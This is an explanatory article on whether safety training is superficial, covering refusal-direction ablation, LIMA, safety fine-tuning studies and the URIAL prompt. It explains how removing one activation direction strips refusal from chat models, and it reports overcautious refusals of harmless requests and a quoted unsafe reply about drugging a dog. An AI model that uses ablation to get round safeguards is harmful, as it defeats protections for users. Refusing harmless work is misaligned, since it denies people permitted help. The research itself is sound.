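# Refusal Directions and the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis

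## What the superficial alignment hypothesis claims and why refusal bears on it

The superficial alignment hypothesis holds that a large language model gains almost all its knowledge and skill in pre-training, the long first stage in which it learns to predict text, and that what its developers do afterwards mainly selects the format and style in which it uses that knowledge. The name dates from May 2023.

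Refusing harmful requests, such as a request for bomb-making instructions, is one of the behaviours that developers train into chatbots after pre-training. In many of these models, researchers can stop most refusals by removing a single direction from the model's internal activations, with little effect on its other abilities. Whether this means that safety training changes a pre-trained model only superficially depends a good deal on what "superficial" means, and people have used the word in at least six different senses.

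### Base models and chat models

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. After "The capital of France is", a good model assigns most of the probability to "Paris" and spreads the rest over thousands of other tokens. To produce text, a program picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it and runs the model again. Pre-training adjusts the model's billions of parameters (numbers also called weights) to raise the probabilities of the tokens that actually come next in an enormous body of text.

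Pretraining produces a base model, which continues documents more readily than it answers questions. Lambert (2025) gives an example in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the base model Llama 3.1 405B continued with George W. Bush, then went on to the governor of Florida, a deadline under a gambling law and some calendar facts about 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a chat model built on the same base model, named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped. Both models had the fact but used it differently, which illustrates the intuition behind the superficial alignment hypothesis.

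Post-training is all the training that comes after pre-training. Lambert divides it into three methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the model again learns to predict the next token, but on example requests with good responses. In preference optimization, people or other models compare responses, and training makes the preferred kind more likely; reinforcement learning from human feedback is the best-known version. The newest method is reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems. A chat model is a model that has learned through post-training to follow instructions in dialogue. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) describes safety training as typically a mix of supervised fine-tuning and preference optimization. The most visible product of safety training is a reply that opens with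 something like "I cannot fulfill your request".

### The residual stream and directions in it

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. For each token, a transformer keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the residual stream. The vector starts out as a representation of the token itself. Each layer reads it, computes something and adds the result back in, so that after layer *L* the vector is a plain sum:

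$$x_L = x_0 + o_1 + o_2 + \dots + o_L$$

Here $x_0$ is the starting vector and $o_1$ to $o_L$ are the layers' contributions. The residual stream does no processing of its own. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, describes it as a shared communication channel. The vector after the last layer determines the next-token probabilities.

The vector has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones, so different layers can store different information in different parts of the space. Elhage and colleagues point out that this information stays where a layer put it unless another layer deletes it. They also note that the individual coordinates are not special, because rotating the whole space, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, would not change the model's behavior. Researchers therefore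 look for meaningful *directions*, which need not line up with any single coordinate.

A direction is a vector $r$ of length one. The component of an activation $x$ along it is the dot product $x \cdot r$, a single number that measures how far $x$ points that way. To find a refusal direction, researchers average the model's activations over many harmful requests, average them again over harmless ones, and take the difference. Directional ablation then subtracts the component while the model runs:

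$$x' = x - (x \cdot r)\,r$$

In two dimensions, with $r = (1, 0)$ and $x = (3, 4)$, the component of $x$ along $r$ is 3, and ablation leaves $(0, 4)$. Ablation removes whatever the model stored along $r$ without changing anything at right angles to it. The opposite operation, activation addition, adds a multiple of $r$.

### The wording of the hypothesis

The superficial alignment hypothesis, as stated in *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023), is that a model acquires its knowledge and capabilities "almost entirely" in pre-training, and that alignment then shows it which "subdistribution of formats" to use in its replies to people. Zhou, Liu and colleagues inferred that if alignment is largely a matter of style, a rather small set of examples should be enough to tune a base model, and they tested this with a thousand examples.

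"Alignment" has a broader meaning here than it usually does in writing about AI safety. Zhou and colleagues meant all fitting of a model to tasks and to users' preferences, most of which has nothing to do with danger. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil et al., 2026) uses "adapted" where others use "aligned" to avoid the confusion. Citing the hypothesis about safety training therefore applies a general claim to a special case, where it might not hold.

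Vergara-Browne and colleagues also complain that nobody had defined "knowledge", "capabilities" or "subdistribution of formats". The complaint is fair, because without definitions it is unclear how much further training a base model can need for a task before we should say it lacked the capability. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) found that performance in mathematical reasoning, coding, instruction following and multi-step questions kept improving with more fine-tuning examples, following a power law. They also found that models could acquire new knowledge after pre-training, and they called the hypothesis "at best, an over-simplification".

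Lambert goes further and calls the hypothesis wrong. His evidence is that base models trained with reinforcement learning on some mathematics problems can learn to write out long chains of reasoning and then score higher on a range of other reasoning tests. Yet he also describes post-training as "elicitation", meaning drawing out potential that the base model already has, which sounds a lot like the hypothesis he rejects. The disagreement seems to be more about how much work elicitation takes than about where the potential came from. He suspects that as post-training grows, even "elicitation" will describe only the less intensive methods. For DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model from early 2025, reinforcement learning took about 147,000 GPU hours, roughly 5 percent of the 2.8 million used for pre-training, and Lambert expects spending on post-training to keep rising.

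Vergara-Browne and colleagues answer the critics by restating the hypothesis as a claim about how short a program can be and still reach a target score using the model's weights. Under this definition, a short program can be enough to bring a base model to a good score even if the best possible score requires a long one.

The word "format" is hard to apply to refusal. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) compared the next-token probabilities of base and chat models and counted safety disclaimers as "stylistic" tokens, along with greetings and words like "However". If "I cannot" is style, then refusal falls under the hypothesis almost by definition. But a chat model refuses a request for help building a bomb and answers a question about baking bread, and telling them apart requires something that looks much more like knowledge. The wording of a refusal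 and the ability to recognize what to refuse could have different origins. The distinction is not merely verbal, since *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) cites earlier findings that models can encode the harmfulness of a request separately from the refusal of it.

### Six meanings of "superficial"

Each of the following claims has gone under the name "superficial" or its near-synonym "shallow".

- *Few examples*: a small set of training examples is enough to turn a base model into a good assistant, as Zhou and colleagues proposed.
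- *Few parameters*: post-training needs to change only a small part of the model's weights, or to add a small number of new ones.
- *Prompt alone*: a well-chosen prompt makes a base model behave like an assistant with no change to its weights, which Lin and colleagues attempted with as few as three worked examples and a general instruction.
- *First tokens*: post-training changes the model's probabilities mainly at the start of a response, which is what Qi and colleagues mean by "shallow safety alignment".
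- *Already there*: the behaviour runs on representations that the base model had before post-training, as *Base LLMs refuse too* argues for refusal in two model families.
- *Easy to remove*: someone with access to the model can take the behaviour out cheaply and without much other damage.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues treat "few examples", "few parameters" and "prompt alone" as versions of one idea, since in each case a person adds little information to the base model and gets a large gain in performance. That seems right for those three, but it does not obviously extend to the rest of the list. "First tokens" concerns where in a response the change appears. Qi and colleagues therefore use "depth" to mean a position in the text, and their deeply aligned model is one that can recover and refuse after its answer has begun badly. "Already there" concerns what the base model had before alignment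 training, and "easy to remove" concerns what happens when somebody attacks the finished model.

Whether a behaviour counts as superficial can depend on both the definition and the behaviour. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (Chen, Perin and colleagues, 2025) defines superficial knowledge as whatever a base model gains when only its final output layer changes. This knowledge was enough for safety and for avoiding toxic language, but it left a clear gap in mathematics. Vergara-Browne and colleagues object that the word "superficial" doesn't single out the output layer, and that training this layer is not an efficient way to adapt a model. The safety result therefore concerns only a few parameters in one part of the model, and it leaves open whether safety is superficial under the other five meanings.

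The literature still often conflates these meanings. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026), for instance, starts by claiming that alignment alters output style more than core capabilities. It cites as support that the changes occur in early tokens, that they occur in stylistic tokens, and that safety gains come from small reorientations of "decision directions". These are three different measurements, and although they may well have a common cause, someone would have to show that they do.

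The confusion also matters in practice, because the different meanings of "superficial" tend to lead to opposite advice. According to *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a critique of using language models to judge other models, the belief that alignment is largely superficial encouraged people to think they could achieve it more cheaply and perhaps without human feedback. That conclusion is natural if "superficial" means that alignment takes few examples. Qi and colleagues, who meant that alignment mostly affects the first few tokens of a response, concluded nearly the opposite, that current safety training is too weak and developers should put more work into making it deep.

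### From a removable direction to superficial training

The inference from refusal directions to the hypothesis runs like this:

1. In a chat model, one direction in the residual stream controls whether the model refuses.
2. Removing that direction costs the model little else.
3. Therefore, safety training is superficial.

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, opens with nearly the same reasoning, that alignment is "shallow in a measurable way" because a model stops refusing when a single direction is edited out. In his test on OLMo-3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, ablation reduced the refusal rate from 0.25 to zero, while the model's score on moral judgement barely changed (0.73 against 0.75). This is a modest demonstration of control because the starting rate was low. More importantly, he adds that the ease of removing refusal does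 not show what the refusal decision was "reading in the first place".

Both premises need some care. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares eleven kinds of refusal and finds a distinct direction for each, though steering along any of them produces much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. A single refusal direction may therefore be a simplification that works well in practice. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety evaluation, accepts the ablation results as causal evidence of a separable mechanism in the model families tested, but calls the depth of safety training an open question of measurement.

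Suppose both premises are true without qualification. If "superficial" in the conclusion means easy to remove, the argument is valid, but the conclusion only repeats the premises. The superficial alignment hypothesis is about what post-training added to a base model, whereas the premises describe only what happens when someone removes something from a chat model.

A small change can remove something that took a lot of work to add. Imagine that a programmer spends a year writing a fraud detector for a bank, and that the detector passes its verdict to the payment system through one yes-or-no variable. Setting that variable to "no" disables the detector completely, and payments still go through. This doesn't show that the bank's software could detect fraud before the programmer arrived, or that the year's work was small. The same edit would have the same effect if the bank had already owned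 a good fraud detector and the programmer had only spent an afternoon connecting it.

The component along a refusal direction resembles that variable. For a given token and layer, it is one number, which the earlier layers have to compute from the text of the request. The direction is one among thousands, but counting dimensions does not show how much computation produces that number, or whether the model learned that computation in pre-training or post-training.

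To support the hypothesis, the argument also needs the premise that if a behaviour is easy to remove from a chat model, post-training must have added little to produce it. The disagreement is over this premise, and ablating more chat models cannot settle it. The base model might already refuse some harmful requests through the same direction, with post-training only strengthening that tendency. It might instead recognize harm well but have no established link from that recognition to refusal, so that post-training had to build the link. Or post-training might have built much of the recognition too. A removable refusal direction in the chat model is compatible with all three possibilities, but only the first fits the hypothesis comfortably.

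## Instruction tuning on a thousand examples

To test their hypothesis, Zhou and colleagues built LIMA ("less is more for alignment"). They took LLaMA 65B, a base model with 65 billion parameters, and fine-tuned it on exactly 1,000 requests with good responses, about 750,000 tokens. They used no preference optimization or reinforcement learning. At the time, other developers were fine-tuning on datasets with millions of examples. The argument is that a thousand examples can't teach a model much about physics, cooking or raising children, so if they are enough to produce a good assistant, the model must have learned all that in pre-training.

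### Building and testing LIMA

Three quarters of the examples came from the internet: 400 from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, 200 from the how-to site wikiHow and 150 from a Reddit forum for short fiction. The researchers wrote 200 more and took the last 50 from an existing collection of language tasks. They wanted requests on many subjects, all with responses in the style of a helpful assistant. They kept only top answers from Stack Exchange with a score of at least 10, and dropped any that were very short, very long or in the first person.

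So more work went into the dataset than its 1,000 examples suggest. Thousands of people had already voted on the Stack Exchange answers, and Zhou and colleagues concede that writing and choosing such examples takes a lot of mental effort and is hard to scale.

In the main test, the researchers gave LIMA and several other models 300 new prompts, and crowd workers picked the better response or called a tie. They preferred the response from GPT-4, then the strongest model, in 57 percent of comparisons and rated LIMA's equal or better in the other 43 percent. LIMA's response was equal or better in 46 percent of comparisons with Anthropic's Claude, 58 percent with Google's Bard and 65 percent with DaVinci003, which OpenAI had trained with human feedback. LIMA also did better than the same base model fine-tuned on Alpaca, a set of 52,000 machine-written examples. This comparison is the cleanest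 because the two models differ only in their post-training.

Each of LIMA's 1,000 training examples had only one request and one response, and in 6 of 10 test conversations the model stopped following the instructions within three exchanges. Zhou and colleagues then added 30 dialogues and retrained the base model. Failures fell from 15 in 42 turns to 1 in 46. Thirty dialogues seem too few to teach a model how conversation works, so they more likely taught it which of its existing abilities to use.

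To find out what made the examples effective, the researchers fine-tuned a smaller LLaMA model, with 7 billion parameters, on different datasets and had ChatGPT grade the responses for helpfulness from 1 to 6. Two thousand varied Stack Exchange examples gave better results than two thousand from wikiHow, where every request is a "how to" question. Filtering the Stack Exchange answers for quality raised grades by half a point. Making the dataset up to sixteen times larger made no visible difference to the grades.

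Later work supports using few examples more than it supports selecting them carefully. Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Long Is More for Alignment*, trained models on the 1,000 examples with the longest responses from standard datasets, and these models consistently beat those trained on LIMA's hand-picked set. Jha et al. (2023), in *LIMIT*, found that 1,000 to 6,000 examples were enough for good results with two other base models, in chat and on traditional benchmarks.

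### Thirteen safety examples

Thirteen of LIMA's training requests were toxic or malicious to some degree. Zhou and colleagues answered them with full or partial refusals that explained why. They then tested the trained model on 30 sensitive requests and judged 80 percent of its responses safe. Ten of the requests had malicious intent, and LIMA responded safely to only six of them.

LIMA refused outright to give a celebrity's address. It did worse when the user did not state their bad intent openly. In one test prompt, a parent whose baby kept waking up wanted something to slip into the neighbours' barking dog's food that would "look natural". LIMA recommended Benadryl, an antihistamine, and gave tablet sizes and advice on how to give it.

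These numbers are so small that one more safe answer would have raised the rate on malicious requests from 60 to 70 percent. Zhou and colleagues also report no results for a version trained without the 13 examples, so it is unclear how much of the safe behaviour came from them. Still, the failures have a pattern. LIMA could refuse a request and explain why, but it did not reliably identify which requests to refuse.

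### How many examples refusal takes

In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) mixed 20,000 general requests from Alpaca with between 100 and 2,000 safety examples, which were harmful instructions mostly answered with refusals. They fine-tuned three base models on each mixture. With no safety examples, LLaMA 7B gave unsafe responses to 44 of the 50 malicious instructions that the researchers checked by hand. Its harmfulness started to fall with the first 100 safety examples, and 500 to 1,000 were enough to reduce it substantially. Its other abilities hardly changed. On BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, it scored 77.16 with no safety examples and 77.09 with 2,000.

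One of their side experiments bears directly on where the knowledge came from. They asked the models for an opinion on hateful claims ("Do you think that...") and separately instructed them to write in support of the same claims. Even the model without safety examples tended to answer the opinion questions safely, but it then wrote the hateful text when told to. Something in the model already separated acceptable statements from unacceptable ones, and this had little influence on whether it followed instructions. (The Alpaca examples may have contributed some of this, so pre-training can't take all the credit.)

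These examples produced crude refusals. After 2,000 safety examples, LLaMA 7B gave overcautious responses to more than half of 50 harmless prompts that sounded dangerous, such as questions about killing weeds. Models trained to refuse harmful *questions* ("How do I break into a house?") also complied more often with harmful *instructions* ("Write a step-by-step guide to breaking into a house") than models trained to refuse instructions. If the models had learned to refuse help with burglary in general, the phrasing should have made little difference.

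In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) got strong refusal from even fewer examples by fine-tuning four newer base models on 1,024 general examples and 256 safety examples. Afterwards, Llama-3.1-8B complied with only 2 percent of the harmful requests in AdvBench, a standard test set. But it also answered only 39 percent of the harmless requests in XSTest that resemble harmful ones. When asked how to blow up a balloon, it apologized, declined and advised caution around balloons.

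Kim and Kim then kept the same 256 harmful requests and changed only the responses. Most safety responses consist of a stock refusal ("I'm sorry, but I cannot...") followed by an explanation of what is wrong with the request. They trained separate copies of the model on responses without the refusal, responses without the explanation, and responses whose explanation named the harmful act instead of mentioning "such a request".

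| Safety responses in training | Harmful requests answered (AdvBench) | Harmless lookalikes answered (XSTest) |
|---|---|---|
| Stock refusal and explanation | 2% | 39% |
| Stock refusal only | 3% | 48% |
| Explanation only | 2% | 71% |
| Explanation that names the act | 4% | 80% |

Every row uses the same requests and the same number of examples. It seems very unlikely that 256 examples taught Llama-3.1-8B the difference between blowing up a house and blowing up a balloon. More plausibly, the base model could already distinguish the two, and the wording of the responses determined whether refusal came to depend on that distinction or on alarming words. This is good evidence that the ability to recognize harm comes from pretraining, as the hypothesis holds. It is weaker evidence that post-training only picks a style, because the training also had to connect recognition to refusal, and it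 did this badly with the usual kind of safety response.

The main comparison includes no model trained on the general examples alone, so it does not show how many of these requests Llama-3.1-8B would have refused anyway. The refusals were also weaker on harder tests. On HarmBench, where 0 is the best possible score, the model trained on full refusals and the one trained only on explanations both scored 0.25.

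The results are similar for reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. In *STAR-1*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2025) filtered 41,000 safety examples down to 1,000, each with a chain of thought that consults a written safety policy. They used these to fine-tune five models that had learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1. The smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, went from 35.8 to 90.3 percent safe responses, and reasoning scores fell by an average of only 1.1 percent across all five. Unlike base models, though, these models had already been through post-training.

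Restoring refusal takes even fewer examples. In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) used a single safety example to restore it in chat models that had lost it through further fine-tuning. In a related experiment, *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) reports that adding 150 randomly chosen safety examples during such fine-tuning lowered a harmfulness score from 2.37 to 1.48, and 150 better-chosen ones lowered it to 1.19. Both results concern models that had already been trained to refuse, so they don't show how many examples it takes to install refusal in a base model. For that, a few hundred seem to be enough if the requests are plainly harmful. No study in this group found a number that was also enough for borderline cases.

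### Skills that keep improving

LIMA's flat quantity curve came from asking ChatGPT how helpful the responses were. Raghavendra and colleagues doubted that such ratings say much about ability, and instead used mostly tasks with answers that can be checked. They fine-tuned base models from the Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral families on growing numbers of examples, up to 7,500 for school mathematics (the GSM8K dataset) and 10,000 for coding. The power law that they fitted to the results is:

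$$P = a\,D^{1/b}$$

Here $P$ is the accuracy in percent, $D$ is the number of examples, and $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to each model and task. The exponent $1/b$ sets how fast accuracy grows. For Llama-3-8B on GSM8K, $a$ is 19.47 and $b$ is 7.66, so the exponent is about 0.13. Using ten times as many examples multiplies accuracy by $10^{0.13}$, or about 1.35, whatever the starting point. The curve gives about 36 percent accuracy for 100 examples, 48 percent for 1,000 and 62 percent for all 7,500.

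Returns diminish steeply, but scores keep rising past a thousand examples. The curve must stop fitting eventually, since it would pass 100 percent at around 280,000 examples. Tasks also differ a lot. For the same model on coding, $b$ is 23.43, and ten times the data raises the score by only about a tenth.

To separate style from reasoning, the researchers collected wrong answers from Llama-3 models at different stages of training and had OpenAI's GPT-4o label the mistakes in each. The training examples followed a fixed format, with a chain of sub-questions and answers, a separator and then the final result. The models had largely learned this format after 100 examples, and further training made little difference to it, but reasoning errors kept falling up to the full dataset. Raghavendra and colleagues also report that, for Llama-3-8B in mathematics, total errors correlate more closely with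 reasoning errors ($r^2$ = 0.98) than with format errors (0.93). The separate error counts are much better evidence, because both correlations are very high and each rests on four versions of the model.

They also trained one copy of Llama-3-8B on the 1,000 LIMA examples and another on 1,000 GSM8K problems. The LIMA copy solved 14.7 percent of the GSM8K test problems, and the other copy solved 46.5 percent. Yet when GPT-4o compared the responses using the prompt from the LIMA study, it preferred the LIMA copy's in 84.4 percent of cases, favoring well-written wrong answers over terse correct ones. On multi-step factual questions, however, GPT-4o preferred the more accurate model. The GSM8K result still casts doubt on any claim that a thousand examples are enough when the evidence consists of preferences between chat responses, as most of LIMA's does.

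Raghavendra and colleagues base their finding about new knowledge on a last experiment. They wrote questions about 100 news events that happened after Llama-3-8B's pre-training data ended, then fine-tuned the model on the events. It correctly answered 65 percent of the direct questions and 37 percent of those that required a further step, such as naming the father of a singer in the news. A copy that they had trained on multi-step reasoning, with no new facts, before fine-tuning it on the events reached 81 and 55 percent. So earlier post-training can improve how well a model absorbs new facts. They present the experiment as evidence against the claim that a model learns its knowledge "entirely" in pre-training, but Zhou and colleagues had written "almost entirely", which learning about a hundred news events does not contradict.

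The power law is the more serious problem for the hypothesis, but it isn't conclusive either. Fewer reasoning errors could mean that the model acquired a new skill or that it came to use an existing one more reliably, and accuracy from a single attempt can't distinguish the two. Vergara-Browne and colleagues also object that criticisms of this kind never specify a target performance. Raghavendra and colleagues did not measure refusal. In the experiments by Bianchi and colleagues, refusal of plainly harmful requests levelled off early, much as format does here, but the treatment of harmless requests that resembled harmful ones got worse with more data.

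### Elicitation and the dispute over reinforcement learning

Lambert explains his view of post-training as elicitation by comparing the base model to the chassis of a Formula 1 car. Teams start the season with a new chassis, then work on aerodynamics and other systems, and the best teams improve more during the season than from one chassis to the next. His language model example is OLMoE, a small open model whose developers raised its average on popular benchmarks from 35 to 48 by replacing the post-training and leaving most of the pre-training unchanged.

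He objects to LIMA's evidence because he argues that training on a few thousand examples can change a model a great deal and raise its scores on a narrow set of chat evaluations, but the gains don't always carry over to harder abilities. That is why Meta would not train its own chat models on LIMA's dataset alone.

Since 2025, researchers have argued over whether reinforcement learning can give a model new abilities or only elicit those it already has. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning by pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. A model with a 1 percent chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 92 percent chance of solving it at least once in 256. The trained models solved more problems at *k* = 1, but the base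 models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 percent more problems at *k* = 128. Yue and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning makes existing solutions more likely and can lose some, whereas training on a stronger model's solutions does extend what a model can solve. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) supports this conclusion for short training runs. Its base model solved, within 64 attempts, all 29 problems that the model got right only after reinforcement learning.

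The replies show that this is not a general law. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026), a base model failed on the hardest problems of an artificial task in all 1,024 attempts, but after reinforcement learning it solved them within 16. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports that a model went from no successes in 128 attempts on a family of puzzles to solving them all. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) attributes the losses that Yue and colleagues saw to overtraining on problems the model can already solve. Training only on problems that the model had failed in all eight attempts raised pass@256 above the base model's. The two sides may also disagree less than they seem to. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) points out that the chance of completing a long chain of reasoning shrinks exponentially with its length.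 A model that gets each step right 80 percent of the time will complete a 50-step solution about once in 70,000 attempts. At 98 percent per step, it will succeed more than a third of the time. The base model could already do each step but would almost never complete the solution, so whether training gave it a new ability is largely a matter of definition.

Refusal is hard to use as evidence in this dispute, because almost any base model will write "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" if sampled often enough. A high pass@k for refusing would therefore mean very little. It would be more informative if a base model were more likely to refuse a request for a bomb recipe than one for a bread recipe. We would need to compare the probabilities that the base and post-trained models assign to the same refusal after each request to test this and to measure how much post-training widens the gap.

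## Comparing base and chat models token by token, and aligning a base model by prompt

Lin and colleagues made roughly this comparison, but mostly on harmless requests, so it is better evidence about chat in general than about refusal. Their attempt to align base models by prompt alone bears on refusal much more directly, because they scored safety separately.

### Ranking the chat model's tokens

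For the measurement, a chat model first responds to a request by greedy decoding, which means picking the most probable token every time. At each position in the response, the researchers give the base model the request plus everything the chat model has written so far, and note how highly the base model ranks the chat model's next token. If the token ranks first, the position is *unshifted*. If it ranks second or third, the position is *marginal*. If it ranks lower, the position is *shifted*, meaning that the base model would probably have written something else.

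For example, when asked who created Superman, a Llama-2 chat model named Jerry Siegel and Joe Shuster, "two American comic book artists and writers". After "comic book", the chat model gave "artists" a probability of 48 percent and "writers" 45 percent. The base model gave "writers" 58 percent, the word fragment "cre" 16 percent and "artists" 13 percent. The position is marginal because "artists" ranks third in the base model's predictions.

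The example also shows that rank is a rough measure. The chat model very nearly produced "writers", which would have made the position unshifted. Rank can also hide large changes in probability. If training raises the base model's top token from 40 to 99 percent, the position still counts as unshifted.

Lin and colleagues averaged the results over 1,000 requests for three pairs of models:

| Base model | Chat model | Unshifted | Marginal | Shifted |
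|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b | Llama-2-7b-chat | 77.7% | 14.5% | 7.8% |
| Llama-2-7b | Vicuna-7b-v1.5 | 82.4% | 12.8% | 4.8% |
| Mistral-7b | Mistral-7b-instruct | 82.2% | 12.5% | 5.2% |

The shifted tokens include greetings ("Hello", "Thank"), connecting words, pieces of apologies and the marker that ends a response. "However" and "cannot" are on the lists for all three pairs. Tokens that state facts are mostly unshifted. In an answer about the smallest dog breed, the base model's first choices included "Chihuahua" and most of the details about its size. This is good evidence that post-training added little factual knowledge.

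The shift also shrinks as the response goes on. Soon after the fifth token, the chat model's chosen token is on average among the base model's top five, and by the end the base model often gives it a probability close to 1. The KL divergence between the two models falls as well. Qi and colleagues later found the same pattern in responses to harmful requests.

Some of this agreement comes from the method, because the base model always reads the chat model's opening and never has to start a response itself. After "Thank you for asking! The", it is fairly obvious that an answer comes next. Lin and colleagues point out that without such an opening, base models often repeat the question or make up new ones. The 77.7 percent therefore measures agreement within a response that the chat model has already begun.

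Each chat model got its official template, which for Llama-2-chat included a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) to be helpful, respectful and safe. The base model got a bare template with headings for the query and the answer. Some of the shifted safety words could therefore come from that system prompt rather than the changed weights.

A low share of shifted tokens doesn't show that training changed only style, either. *The Imitation Game* (2026) repeats the measurement on models trained for reasoning and mathematics. Supervised fine-tuning left 78.9 percent of positions unshifted and shifted 5.5 percent, much like the chat models above, and reinforcement learning changed less. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) likewise finds that reinforcement learning on checkable tasks substantially changes only a small fraction of next-token distributions. This training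 was meant to produce more correct answers, so Lin and colleagues' case for style has to rest mainly on which tokens shifted rather than how many. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) accepts their case for chat but argues that reasoning may be less superficial.

### URIAL, a prompt in place of post-training

If post-training mostly teaches a model to sound like an assistant, a prompt that demonstrates the style should have much of the same effect. Lin and colleagues wrote such a prompt, called URIAL ("untuned LLMs with restyled in-context alignment"). It is a fixed text of 1,011 tokens, placed before every request, that contains a general instruction, adapted from Llama-2-chat's system prompt, and three worked examples.

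In one example, the user asks about types of renewable energy, and in another, how a detective can get a confession without violating a suspect's rights. In the third, the user asks for the best way to torture a friend who stole their money. The sample answer expresses sympathy, declines to help, and suggests talking to someone or reporting the theft. The general instruction also forbids harmful content and allows the assistant to reject controversial topics, so the prompt includes both a rule about refusing and an example of it.

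The test set had 800 ordinary requests and 200 meant to draw out harmful answers. GPT-4 scored the answers to the ordinary requests from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth and engagement. ChatGPT scored the answers to the other 200 only on safety. The table gives two of the six scores and the average of all six.

| Model | Method | Helpfulness | Safety | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
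| Llama-2-7b | Bare template | 3.05 | 1.57 | 2.90 |
| | Three plain examples | 3.32 | 1.97 | 3.18 |
| | Three retrieved examples | 3.98 | 2.17 | 3.72 |
| | URIAL | 4.22 | 4.29 | 4.33 |
| | URIAL with eight examples | 4.08 | 4.97 | 4.37 |
| | Post-training (chat model) | 4.10 | 5.00 | 4.47 |
| Mistral-7b | URIAL | 4.57 | 4.92 | 4.63 |
| | Post-training (instruct model) | 4.36 | 4.75 | 4.44 |
| Llama-2-70b | Bare template | 3.70 | 1.50 | 3.33 |
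| | URIAL with one example | 4.60 | 4.88 | 4.62 |
| | URIAL | 4.72 | 4.96 | 4.74 |
| | Post-training (chat model) | 4.50 | 5.00 | 4.67 |

With the two stronger base models, URIAL beat the official chat versions on average. Human judges compared responses to 100 of the requests and mostly called a tie (71 percent of cases for Mistral-7b, 75 percent for Llama-2-70b). In the remaining cases, they preferred URIAL about two to one.

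The row for retrieved examples is the most useful one for refusal. For each request, the researchers searched 800,000 instruction-response pairs for the three most similar instructions and put those pairs in the prompt. This made Llama-2-7b almost as helpful as URIAL did, but its safety score stayed at 2.17. So a base model can become a fairly good assistant without refusing. The 70-billion-parameter model, however, scored 4.88 on safety when its only example was the one about renewable energy. The written rule was apparently enough, since the prompt contained no example of a refusal.

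### What URIAL shows about refusal

A base model can decline harmful requests when its context describes or shows an assistant that declines them. Neither the rule nor the example about torture explains how to recognize dangerous requests on other subjects, so the model must already have had most of that ability. This fits what Kim and Kim found by changing only the wording of their safety examples.

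URIAL is weaker evidence about what safety training does. Under a bare template, the same base models scored about 1.5 on safety, so whatever they knew about harm had little effect on what they wrote. Chat models generally refuse without any reminder (although Llama-2-chat had its usual system prompt in this test), so post-training must at least make refusal the default. The scores don't show whether it does this by strengthening whatever the prompt activates in the base model or by building something else with the same effect.

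The safety test also contained no harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, the kind on which models fine-tuned on a few hundred safety examples did worst. In one encouraging example from Lin and colleagues, Llama-2-70b-chat refused to suggest a twist for a murder mystery because it would not promote "harmful or illegal activities", while the base model with URIAL offered ten ideas. But they chose this example to illustrate oversensitivity in chat models, so it doesn't show how often the base model with URIAL would make the same mistake.

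### The remaining gap to tuned models

URIAL looks less impressive on newer models and on a different benchmark. In *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) tested it on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades a model's answers to a question and a follow-up on a scale up to 10. The official chat model had a higher average than the base model with URIAL in all nine pairs. The gap was small for the two models that Lin and colleagues had also used: URIAL scored 7.11 against 7.20 for Llama-2-70B, and 6.67 against 6.85 for the first version of Mistral-7B. It was larger for Llama-3-70B, at 6.40 against 8.74, and for GPT-4, whose base model OpenAI let the researchers use, at 6.50 against 8.99.

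Much of the gap comes from the follow-up questions. GPT-4's base model scored 7.96 on first questions and 5.04 on follow-ups, while the chat model scored about 9 on both. URIAL's examples each contain only one exchange. Adding a second exchange to each raised Llama-3.1-8B's follow-up score from 5.31 to 6.44, still well below its chat version's 7.73. LIMA also did worse on follow-ups, and adding thirty dialogues to its training data mostly fixed the problem.

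The prompt may also have contributed less than it first appeared. Lin and colleagues always took the most probable token and penalized repetition. Under such settings, Zhao and colleagues found that the second version of Mistral-7B scored 6.61 on first questions without any examples, against 7.00 with URIAL. When they sampled more randomly, the base model's score dropped sharply, while the chat model did about equally well under every setting. Fine-tuning had evidently made bad lower-ranked tokens less likely, a change that comparing only the top choices would miss.

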